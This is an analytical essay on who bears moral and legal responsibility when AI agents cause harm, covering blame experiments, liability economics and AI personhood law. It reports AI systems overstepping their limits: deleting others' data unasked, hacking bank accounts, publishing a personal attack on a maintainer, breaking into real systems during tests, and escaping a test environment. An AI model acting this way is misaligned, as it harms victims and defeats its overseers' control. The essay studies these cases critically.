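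Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the alternatives open to them out of these measures. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, and shoots at a stranger for fun. If the stranger dies, the man's degree of blame is 1/6. A surgeon has the same degree of blame if her patient dies in an operation that kills one in six, even if the patient would certainly have died without it. So a developer whose degree of blame is 0.05 may be blameless if the risk was worth taking, or seriously at fault if a day's work would have removed it.

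Beckers also sets aside responsibility that comes with a role, such as a captain's responsibility for whatever happens on the ship, and treats blame as a further question. He assumes that an AI has control over an action whenever its program is running correctly. An AI could meet that condition without owning its actions.

### Defining gaps and diffusion

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a simpler, yes-or-no test. Someone is responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. There is a gap when nobody meets this condition, and diffusion when more than one party does. In the bank-account case, the developer could have made sure that this agent robbed no one by not releasing it, the firm by not deploying it, and the agent by staying out of the account, so responsibility is diffused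 among the three. If we leave out the agent because it is only a program, the developer and the firm are still responsible, and there is still no gap.

Diffusion in this sense doesn't make anyone less responsible. Jiang and Naumov dislike it because it can lead to a "circle of blame", in which each party blames another, and to the bystander effect, in which everyone waits for somebody else to step in. An AI that could be responsible would give the others one more party to blame.

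But the definition gives some strange results. Naumov's uncle once braked for a yellow light, and the lorry behind crashed into his car and broke his neck. By this definition the uncle was responsible for the collision, because he could have prevented it by driving on, and the lorry driver was not, because he couldn't have stopped in time. In another example, a prisoner will escape execution only if a clemency board and a governor both support him, and both refuse. Neither could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible, although most people would say that both are.

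Jiang and Naumov take the requirement that a responsible person could have done otherwise from Frankfurt, but Frankfurt stated that principle to attack it, using cases like the one where a demon would have made Zappa play the banjo. Their definition also has no knowledge condition, which is why there is no gap under it in the bank-account case, where the developer and the firm would mainly argue that they couldn't have known.

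The article's main results are about computation. Even when each party acts only once and in a fixed order, checking whether an arrangement can produce a gap is very hard in general, because the number of combinations to consider grows exponentially with the number of parties. Checking for diffusion is hard, but less so. But checking that an arrangement is free of both is no harder than checking for diffusion alone.

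A second article, *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), examines who is responsible for a responsibility gap itself. In its example, nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the chair assigned the paper to a reviewer who never read it, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to no one, no reviewer is responsible, and the chair is responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that when several parties act in turn and an avoidable harm results, someone is always responsible for the harm, or for the lack of anyone responsible for it, and so on through higher levels. The number of levels needed never exceeds the number of parties.

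A manager who let the agent move money without assigning anyone to check its transfers would be in much the same position as the chair. But the proof assumes that each party acts once and knows what the earlier parties did, whereas an AI agent may take thousands of steps that nobody sees. The proof also doesn't show that the responsible party is human.

### A theorem about loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, reach a gloomier conclusion about systems in which people and AI agents keep reacting to one another. They set four requirements for assigning responsibility for an outcome, and allow AI agents to bear some of it:

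- Only parties who had some effect on the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- No party's share can be greater than the probability it could have given the outcome beforehand.
- At least one party's share must be more than negligible.
- The shares must add up to 1.

They argue that in some of these systems, no assignment can meet all four. They score an AI's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The more autonomous the AIs are, the harder it is for anyone in the loop to foresee the outcome. If the least autonomous AI scores 0.7, nobody's foresight can be better than 0.3. The shares in a loop of three parties then add up to at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. In general, a loop of *n* parties has such a shortfall when the least autonomous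 AI scores above 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.67 for three.

If the theorem is right, making an AI capable of responsibility won't always close the gap, because AI agents are subject to the same limit on foresight as people. But the requirement that shares add up to 1 again treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it partly by citing joint and several liability, a rule that makes each of several wrongdoers liable for the victim's whole loss, though she can collect only once. This hardly supports the idea that one party's responsibility leaves less for the others. They also show that lowering the required total, say to 0.8, only moves the threshold. If no total is required, though, three parties with shares of 0.3 are each responsible to some extent, and there is no gap to fill.

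The limit on foresight is doubtful too. It would give the man with the revolver at most a sixth of the responsibility for killing the stranger, because he had only a one in six chance of doing it. It also ignores what people should have foreseen. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they say this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it fits real organisations.

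The theorem probably doesn't cover the bank-account case, since the clerk gave one instruction and the agent did the rest. Where there is a loop, the proof assumes that nobody outside it can affect the outcomes, so only those inside can be responsible for them. But a developer who could have withheld the system, or an executive who could have switched it off, can affect what the loop produces, and the proof gives them no share of the responsibility.

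## How people assign blame when the AI can be blamed

People may blame other people less when they can blame an AI, even if they have no good reason to. Customers who blame the AI may lose interest in the firm that deployed it. Psychologists study this by telling people stories about AI systems that cause harm and asking whom they blame. The systems in the stories don't clearly own their actions in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, so the answers can't show whether the blame is fitting. But the answers are still relevant to responsibility laundering, which only requires people to believe that the AI is to blame.

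### Mock jurors who had to let the AI off

In the mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, from November 2026, 199 Americans each judged two of four stories, which produced 398 records. In one story, two neighbours, an electronics seller and a restaurant owner, share a web server. The restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website but doesn't mention that the server also holds his neighbour's data. The AI finds the server full and, without asking, deletes all ordering and delivery data more than a week old, which costs the electronics seller $100,000.

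After a short lesson on legal fault, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that built and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI more often where it had helped cause the harm. It received some fault in 37% of the records about the deleted data and about 10% of those about a man with a kidney condition who fasted on a friend's advice. In the fasting story, the AI had supplied a safe diet plan and warned people with kidney conditions to see a doctor. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it hadn't checked with anyone, and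 put no separate blame on the company. Another gave it 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

At first, three participants gave identical answers about a novelist whose manuscript leaked after an editor uploaded it to an AI. Their answers differed once they could no longer blame the AI.

| | Novelist (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
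| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, while Participant B raised everyone's share in proportion. Participant C blamed the novelist and the editor more than before and the company less, although there was no new information about any of them.

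The study calls it "blame leakage" when part of the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. If the company is expected to take on the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. In the rest, the company took on all or nearly all of the AI's share. If a proportional increase in everyone's share doesn't count as leakage, the figure falls to 26 of 95 records (27%). The study doesn't give the average share that the company took on.

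The fairer measure depends on how the juror saw the AI. A juror who saw it as a careless employee has reason to assign its share of the blame to the company. One who saw it as a separate wrongdoer might treat it like a thief the police never caught, and divide its share among everyone else at fault.

The shares had to add up to 100% in both rounds, so someone else's share had to rise once the AI no longer had one. The experiment therefore can't show whether jurors blamed the company less because they could blame the AI. It does show that a company may avoid some of the AI's blame even after everyone accepts that the AI can't bear it.

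The study connects leakage with what Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects a machine and the company behind it. In the bank-account case, the clerk would be most likely to end up in this position because her request set the agent to work, even though she asked for something lawful and had no say in what the agent could access. Leakage to victims can also cost them money, since many courts reduce a victim's compensation by her share of the fault.

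In a final round, most participants learned about a legal rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is at least half at fault. They rarely changed their findings enough to cross the threshold, doing so in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 for participants who learned only about rules without thresholds. One participant reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

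### When the AI chooses the crime

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants in Britain and the United States score each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without taking blame away from another. In one version of the story, which is close to the bank-account case, a man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. In other versions, Brown orders the hacking, or the AI sets itself the goal of getting money after he mentions his political ambitions.

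| Version of the story | Blame of the user | Blame of the AI | Blame of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a known danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses hacking, developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

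Brown's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the crime. This seems reasonable, because asking for money is different from ordering a burglary. When the AI also chose the goal, the scores hardly changed.

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI told Brown to make money quickly and he decided to hack the accounts. Participants then gave Brown 94 and the AI 26, about half the 50 that Brown had received when he gave the vague instruction. So people seem to expect more of a person who instructs an AI than of an AI that instructs a person. Perhaps they think that a person can always refuse, whereas an AI more or less carries out what its user starts.

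The developer's blame score of 82 is evidence against the idea that an AI effectively shields its developer from blame. The developer received more blame than the AI, even though the AI had chosen and carried out the theft. The developer also scored about the same whether the AI received 49 or 68, but the developer's conduct differed between those two versions. In one, it had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it hadn't tested the AI well enough to find out. The developer wasn't careful in either version, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would blame a developer that took every reasonable precaution.

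When the AI chose the crime, adding a negligent developer lowered Brown's blame from 50 to 36, even though the version with the developer also said that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. That drop was only just statistically significant, and the drop in the AI's blame, from 74 to 68, was not significant. When Brown had ordered the hacking, adding a developer made no real difference to his blame.

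In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame fell to 28, while the model received 70 and the tool 79. The scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total, but participants still blamed Brown less when the story contained more suspects. A firm could exploit this dilution by describing its agent as a collection of products from several suppliers. However, these comparisons are between separate groups of volunteers. The people who read about the developer or the two components were several years older, on average, than those who read the original story, which might account for some of the difference.

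### Seeing a mind in the machine

People blame a machine more readily if it seems human. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an early experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task. A company could use this effect to shift responsibility onto the machine only if blaming the machine more led people to blame the company less.

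Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested for this effect using stories based on real incidents, including one about a photo program that labelled pictures of African Americans as gorillas. In the first study, 180 participants rated the AI's mind on a seven-point scale, answering questions about whether it could plan its actions and feel emotions. They then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI received about 8%, the programmer 40% and the company 35%. For each extra point in their rating of the AI's mind, participants gave the AI nearly 4 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 fewer. The programmer's and the government's shares didn't fall significantly.

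Because the total was fixed, the AI's extra share had to come from somebody, but it didn't have to come mainly from the company. It is less clear whether seeing a mind in an AI leads people to blame it or the reverse, since people who want to blame an AI may credit it with a mind to justify doing so. Joo therefore ran experiments that changed how participants saw the AI. In one, an AI decided which medical workers would get Covid vaccines first, and Joo presented it to some participants as a tall 30-year-old man named Tay who liked hiking and had a dog. Joo concludes that seeing a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it. Joo also told the science news service behind Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* that this perception reduces blame on "human stakeholders". The first study supports this for the company but not for the programmer.

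Mello et al. asked 430 people about an AI home assistant that did both good and bad things. More human-like descriptions led them to blame the assistant more. Participants who held the assistant more responsible also tended to hold the company that created it less responsible, with a strong correlation of −0.68. This doesn't establish that a human-like description lowers blame of the company, because people may already differ on whether machines or the companies behind them are in control, whatever the description. In a separate experiment by Mello et al., more human-like language made people trust a chatbot more. Companies thus have a commercial reason to humanise their products, apart from any reduction in blame.

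The mock-juror study fits less well. Its participants rated how far the AI systems they used in daily life could plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. These ratings correlated only weakly, at about 0.1, with how much fault they gave the AI in the stories. Even so, the evidence that a human-like AI attracts blame is stronger than the evidence that it takes blame away from a company.

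### When an AI colleague makes a person look worse

Working with an AI can also increase the blame a person receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. The studies described a two-member team that processed bank loans and did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was always human, the other was either an AI or a second human, and the story didn't indicate which of them was at fault. Participants held the first person 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI.

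People blamed a human more for working with an AI than with another human, even when they imagined themselves as that human. In one study, participants who imagined working with an AI rated their own blame at 56, while those who imagined a human colleague rated it at 45. This is surprising because people usually prefer to blame somebody else. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy, not perceived mind, explained the difference. Participants saw the AI as confined to a narrow role, so the human was the one who could have questioned or overruled it.

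If that explanation is right, people might not place this extra blame on someone whose AI colleague seemed to make its own decisions. They might instead blame that person about as much as someone with a human colleague. In these studies, people with human colleagues still scored between 41 and 55. The firm in the bank-account case might therefore get less blame than if its agent were only a program, but it would probably still get some. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these studies read about an AI with more autonomy than usual.

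*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports that people blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same decisions. Its two experiments, with 200 participants each, used real bail cases. In one the AI advised a judge, and in the other it made the decision itself. Participants expected both AI systems and humans to justify their decisions, but they gave humans more of the authority and more of the duty to protect defendants' rights. They evidently thought an AI could deserve blame for a bad decision even if it was not the right one to put in charge.

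People who can answer in their own words often blame several parties. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) reports interviews in which participants who thought an AI had behaved badly also criticised the person using it. One said, "You can always just walk away," and others blamed the programmer. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people examples of manipulative chatbot behaviour. Participants variously held companies and developers, the model, or users responsible, and often described responsibility as shared or unclear.

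### An AI that admits fault

These experiments varied whether the AI chose the crime, how human it seemed, or whether it took a human colleague's place. None varied whether the AI accepted responsibility for what it had done. An AI could have all of these features without owning its actions. Tay's having a dog, for example, has no bearing on whether he could answer for how he handed out vaccines.

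An admission by the AI might move blame away from the firm or toward it. If the debt-collecting agent told customers that entering their accounts was its own decision and that it was wrong, some might be satisfied and leave the firm alone. Others might ask who gave such an agent their personal details. The first reaction is more likely given the finding about autonomy, but many customers could have both.

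Researchers could test this by varying what the agent says. It would admit fault in one version, insist in another that it had only followed the clerk's instruction, and say nothing in a third. Every version would state that no one at the firm had ordered the break-in. Half the participants would read that the firm had been careless, and the rest that it had taken every precaution. They would score the agent, the firm and the developer separately. If participants blamed the careless firm less when the agent admitted fault, they would be doing so for no good reason, because the admission doesn't change what the firm did.

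### How organisations talk about fault

Experiments give people a fixed account of what happened, but in real incidents companies help to shape that account. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 AI professionals, including engineers, lawyers and researchers. It describes "accountability displacement", in which those responsible shift accountability to somebody else. A company might do this through disclaimers, terms of service or design choices that put the burden on users. It might also give someone formal responsibility for a system without the authority to intervene in it. One engineer compared AI developers with an aircraft manufacturer that blames a supplier, and a researcher spoke of "accountability washing". Because the study relies on experts' views rather than observations of companies shifting blame, it doesn't show how common this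 is.

Nguyen and colleagues also examine an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and OpenClaw's default template for agents included the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Those comments appeared mainly in discussions that linked to the agent's blog rather than to his account of events.

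For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. People could see only the agent and could hardly blame an operator they knew nothing about. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a case where accountability was impossible under the existing arrangements, partly because AI systems lack the capacities that accountability requires. But much of the trouble came from the operator's anonymity, which doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap. A person who throws a brick through a window and runs away is still responsible for the damage, even while nobody knows who did it.

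Larger developers can't hide this way, and Anthropic's incident reports criticise both its models and the conditions in which they ran. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In its assessment of the AISI incident, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

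This is the language of blame, but it doesn't obviously excuse Anthropic. A carmaker that calls its brakes unreliable is criticising itself, because it made the brakes. If a model owned its actions, the same words could do more to excuse the developer. A bank that calls one of its traders dishonest is partly saying that the fault was his, not the bank's. But the bank would still have to explain why nobody was checking his trades, just as a developer would have to explain the misconfiguration.

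OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report of November 2026, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The phrase implies that the incident was serious, but it could describe a failure by the agents, the company or both.

### Whether people can blame both

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr argues that it is dangerous to blame AI at all, because treating it as a moral agent makes people forget that it is a tool somebody built, often for a commercial purpose. The more people humanise AI, the more easily its creators can dodge responsibility. Even saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes something up contributes to this. Wasserziehr points out that nobody has traditionally called industrial machines "strong", although they can lift far more than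 people.

Part of this warning depends on AI being a tool. If an AI did own its actions, calling it a moral agent would be accurate, and people shouldn't deny that just because companies might exploit it. But the psychological risk would remain and might even grow, since a company could direct attention to its AI without exaggerating.

One reply is that people can blame both the AI and its makers. Lima and colleagues discuss holding AI systems responsible alongside humans, which they think would be consistent with public opinion. Carro and Lagnado's participants did something similar, giving the developer 82 and the AI 68. The mock-juror study also cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, and expected developers to pay more.

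This reply shows what people can do when researchers name every party and ask about each one. A news story about a rogue AI may never name the firm's managers, and the customers may not know that anyone decided to let the agent work without supervision. People are also more likely to settle on a single culprit when asked who robbed the customers. If an inquiry asked separately what the agent, the firm and the developer had each done wrong, blaming the agent would be less likely to protect the firm and the developer.

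## Legal liability when the AI is said to have acted on its own

Courts can ask what each party did wrong, but they must also decide who pays. Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed sum that the liable parties split. If the debt-collecting agent had its own money and the law made it pay, the firm would owe less. A firm that expects to pay less for a harm has less reason to prevent it.

### An owner with less to lose

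In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explains that defendants who can't pay for all the harm they cause tend to take too little care, because damages beyond what they own cost them nothing.

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and its owner could cut that chance to 2% by spending $5 million on testing and monitoring. The spending is worthwhile because it would reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $2 million. An owner who is liable for the whole harm would also save money by taking this care, since he would expect to pay $7 million ($5 million for testing and monitoring and $2 million in damages) instead of $10 million in damages.

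Now suppose the law treats the AI as a separate entity and lets victims claim only against that entity. The owner has invested $20 million in it and can't lose more than that. If he does nothing, he has a 10% chance of losing it all, an expected loss of $2 million. Taking care cuts the expected loss to $400,000 but costs $5 million, for a total of $5.4 million. He therefore saves money by not taking care, which makes the harm five times as likely. If the harm occurs, the victims recover only a fifth of what they lost.

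Care is worth its cost to the owner if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the amount he could lose, is greater than that cost. Here care reduces the risk by 8 percentage points, so it is worth its cost only if he could lose more than $62.5 million.

A legislature might instead make the AI pay first and the owner pay the rest. If the AI's money came from the owner, he still stands to lose the full $100 million and will take care. But if the AI has earned $40 million that belongs to it, the owner is liable for only $60 million, which is slightly too little to make care worthwhile.

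| Who pays for the harm | Owner's expected cost without care | Owner's expected cost with care | Does care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, in full | $10 million | $7 million | Yes |
| Only an entity in which he has invested $20 million | $2 million | $5.4 million | No |
| Only an entity in which he has invested $62.5 million | $6.25 million | $6.25 million | Makes no difference |
| The AI pays $40 million of its own, the owner $60 million | $6 million | $6.2 million | No |

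In the last case the victims get all the money they are owed, but the owner still stops taking care. The AI itself might be careful, either to keep its $40 million or because it cares about the people it could harm. However, it can't decide how thoroughly its developer tests it before release, or whether a firm gives it customers' personal details.

Limited liability can also encourage people to use dangerous systems that aren't worth using. If the system earned its owner $6 million, it would do more harm than good, because its expected cost is $7 million even with proper care. But an owner with only $20 million at stake would run it without that care and expect to come out $4 million ahead.

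Compulsory insurance would make sure that victims got paid. It would also restore the owner's reason to take care if the insurer could tell careful owners from careless ones. Leaving aside its own costs and profit, an insurer covering the full $100 million would then have to charge a careless owner $10 million and a careful one $2 million, so an owner who spent $5 million on care would save $8 million in premiums. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge both the same, and the careful owner gets nothing back for the money he spent. Insurers have centuries of records about ships sinking, but very little information about the risks of a newly released AI model.

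### Entities that cost nothing to create

A rule requiring every AI entity to hold enough money to cover its liabilities may fail, for reasons Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability, under which owners can lose only what they put into an entity. Since AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, owners could divide their business among a great many of them.

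Suppose the owner runs ten copies of the system in one company that holds $100 million, and there is a 10% chance that one of the copies will do $100 million of harm. He has a strong financial reason to take care. He then moves each copy into its own company with $10 million. The total capital hasn't changed, but a victim can now reach only the $10 million in the company whose copy did the harm. The owner's expected loss is now $1 million without care and $5.2 million with it, so he stops taking care. To restore his incentive, regulators would have to make each company hold more than $62.5 million, or more than $625 million in total.

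People have limited their liability this way without AI. In the 1960s a New York taxi owner divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. One of the cabs hit a man named John Walkovszky, and the state's highest court held in 1966 that dividing the fleet was not enough to make the owner personally liable. But setting up companies takes some time and money, and each company needed at least one taxi to operate.

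Zucca's second problem is that many entities may run on the same model. Insurance pools mostly independent risks, so the many policyholders who have no accident in a given year pay for the few who do. If one defect makes thousands of agents break into bank accounts in the same week, there may be too few unaffected policyholders to cover the losses. The developer is best placed to prevent such a defect, but Zucca says it bears only a small fraction of the resulting harm under current liability rules.

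Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. A lender that passes on all the risk has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay, so regulators make it keep at least 5%. A developer also passes on risk, but to the people its model might harm, who never agreed to it and can't put a price on it. Zucca calculates that a developer would take efficient care only if it kept nearly all of the loss that deployers can't pay. If nobody can observe its safety work, the developer would have to bear all the harm caused by its model's defects.

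The third problem is rare disasters. Some insurance rules require a company to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving each year, which means all but the worst year in 200. If a shared defect has a one in 300 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, a company can satisfy that rule without holding any capital for it. Reducing the chance to one in 3,000 wouldn't lower the capital it had to hold, so the rule doesn't reward prevention.

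Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if the law combined the liability of all entities under common control, made developers liable for defects in their models and required them to hold capital to pay. These conditions would remove most of the protection an owner might have wanted from a separate entity. Making an AI a legal person would do little damage under them, but a firm hoping to leave its debts with the AI would have no reason to seek legal personhood for it.

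### The case for and against legal personhood

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied that year in *Of, for, and by the People*. They accept that a legislature could do this, since companies are already legal persons without resembling human beings. But they object that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, and that victims would struggle to hold the robots to account.

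The International Tin Council shows how a legal person can shield its members from liability. The Council, whose members were governments, bought tin to keep the price up until it ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that the Council was a separate legal person, so its creditors couldn't make the governments pay its debts.

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also oppose personhood, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They hold that liability must ultimately fall on human beings or existing legal persons such as companies, though they think it is too simple to call AI systems "mere tools". Depending on how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is, they would apply ordinary fault liability, strict liability or a ban. Pope Leo XIV made a moral version of the objection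 in October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

In the United States, Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or running companies. Such laws stop a firm from transferring its debts to an AI with legal personhood, but they don't by themselves make the firm pay.

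The best case for personhood concerns AI systems that have no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. The paper proposes a remedy based on shipping law, under which a court can "arrest" a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it to pay the victims. A court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's money or shut down its software. On this view, personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can separate, so they could make an AI subject to sanctions without giving it a vote.

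In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) deny that these cases make ships into persons. American courts have also let other property be named as a defendant without blaming it, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. The procedure lets a court decide who gets the property when its owner is missing. If that is right, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person, at least where a statute allowed it. Whether or not the agent was a person, its victims would collect only what it had, so a compulsory insurance fund would probably help them more than a new legal status.

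Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of legal person. Companies are fictional persons, created by law. Human beings have what international lawyers call legal identity, which the law only recognises, and which brings basic rights such as due process and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues expect that treating all AI systems as objects will eventually strain the law, for example when people want to marry their companion robots or leave them money. They think courts may be able to manage today's liability disputes while still treating all AI systems as objects.

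If the firm's agent became a fictional person, the firm could own it much as a parent company owns a subsidiary, and might lose only what it had invested. If the agent had legal identity instead, the firm could hardly own it at all. An AI that owned its actions might have a moral claim to legal identity, but a firm looking for a liability shield would want the agent to be a fictional person.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have proposed treating AI systems like dogs, as Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* They sort systems by how dangerous each one is and whether anyone can answer for it. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian and an AI that controls a car is a pit bull, but both have owners who must pay for the harm the AI does. Low-risk models that are freely copied are foxes, which people mostly tolerate. Dangerous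 systems that no one controls are wolves, which medieval England tried to exterminate.

OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which Farrar gives as an example of something close to a wolf, had an identifiable and very rich developer. They were more like a pit bull that had got out of the garden. It would be a mistake to treat an AI as ownerless just because its owner lost control of it.

### Saying in court that the AI did it

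The best-known attempt to escape liability by pointing to an AI's independence is still Air Canada's. The airline argued, as Schneier (2026) recalls in *AI and Liability*, that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision, which awarded about 800 Canadian dollars, came from a small-claims tribunal and so doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning would still apply to a chatbot that owned its actions, because the airline would have been just as careless in failing to check what the chatbot told people.

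In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. According to Schneier, a security expert, the court rejected the arguments that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier agrees with the ruling because a company that hired people to write the summaries would be liable for their errors. If companies could escape liability by using an AI instead, they would have a reason to replace careful staff with error-prone machines.

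California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They can't argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. The statute doesn't make defendants automatically liable, and they can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that another person or entity was at fault.

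The second of these defences could become important if an AI were a legal person. A firm might then argue that it was only pointing to the fault of another entity, not relying on the AI's autonomy. A court might reject this argument, since the legislature obviously wanted to prevent it. But legislators who made AI systems legal persons would be wise to rule it out explicitly at the same time.

The argument that an AI acted on its own would help a company most in places where each wrongdoer pays only its own share of the damages. In Colorado, for example, a defendant in a negligence case generally pays in proportion to its fault, and can ask the court to assign part of the fault to someone who isn't in the case. One mock juror gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleted data worth $100,000. If a real Colorado jury had agreed, and the AI had been a legal person with no money, the victim could have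 lost $65,000 of her compensation. Under joint and several liability, she could have collected the whole sum from the company.

New EU rules avoid the problem for some kinds of harm. They apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and count software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product must pay even if it wasn't careless, and its liability doesn't shrink because someone else's act contributed to the damage. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. So the developer of Matthias's lift couldn't escape liability just by saying that the lift had learned its faulty behaviour from the office workers.

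The rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so the customers whose money the agent took would probably have to rely on other laws. A developer may have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict that defence. This is close to the excuse that produces the responsibility gap, but it depends on what anyone could have known, not just on what the developer knew.

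### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Two lawsuits against OpenAI will test some of these ideas. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards when it tested its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

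Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The lawsuit concerns what OpenAI did, so it doesn't depend on whether the agents were tools or were themselves responsible. English law has taken the same approach when the wrongdoers were human. In 1962 boys from a young offenders' institution escaped while their guards were asleep and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held in 1970 that the government could be liable for its officers' carelessness, although no one doubted that the boys had chosen to take the boat out.

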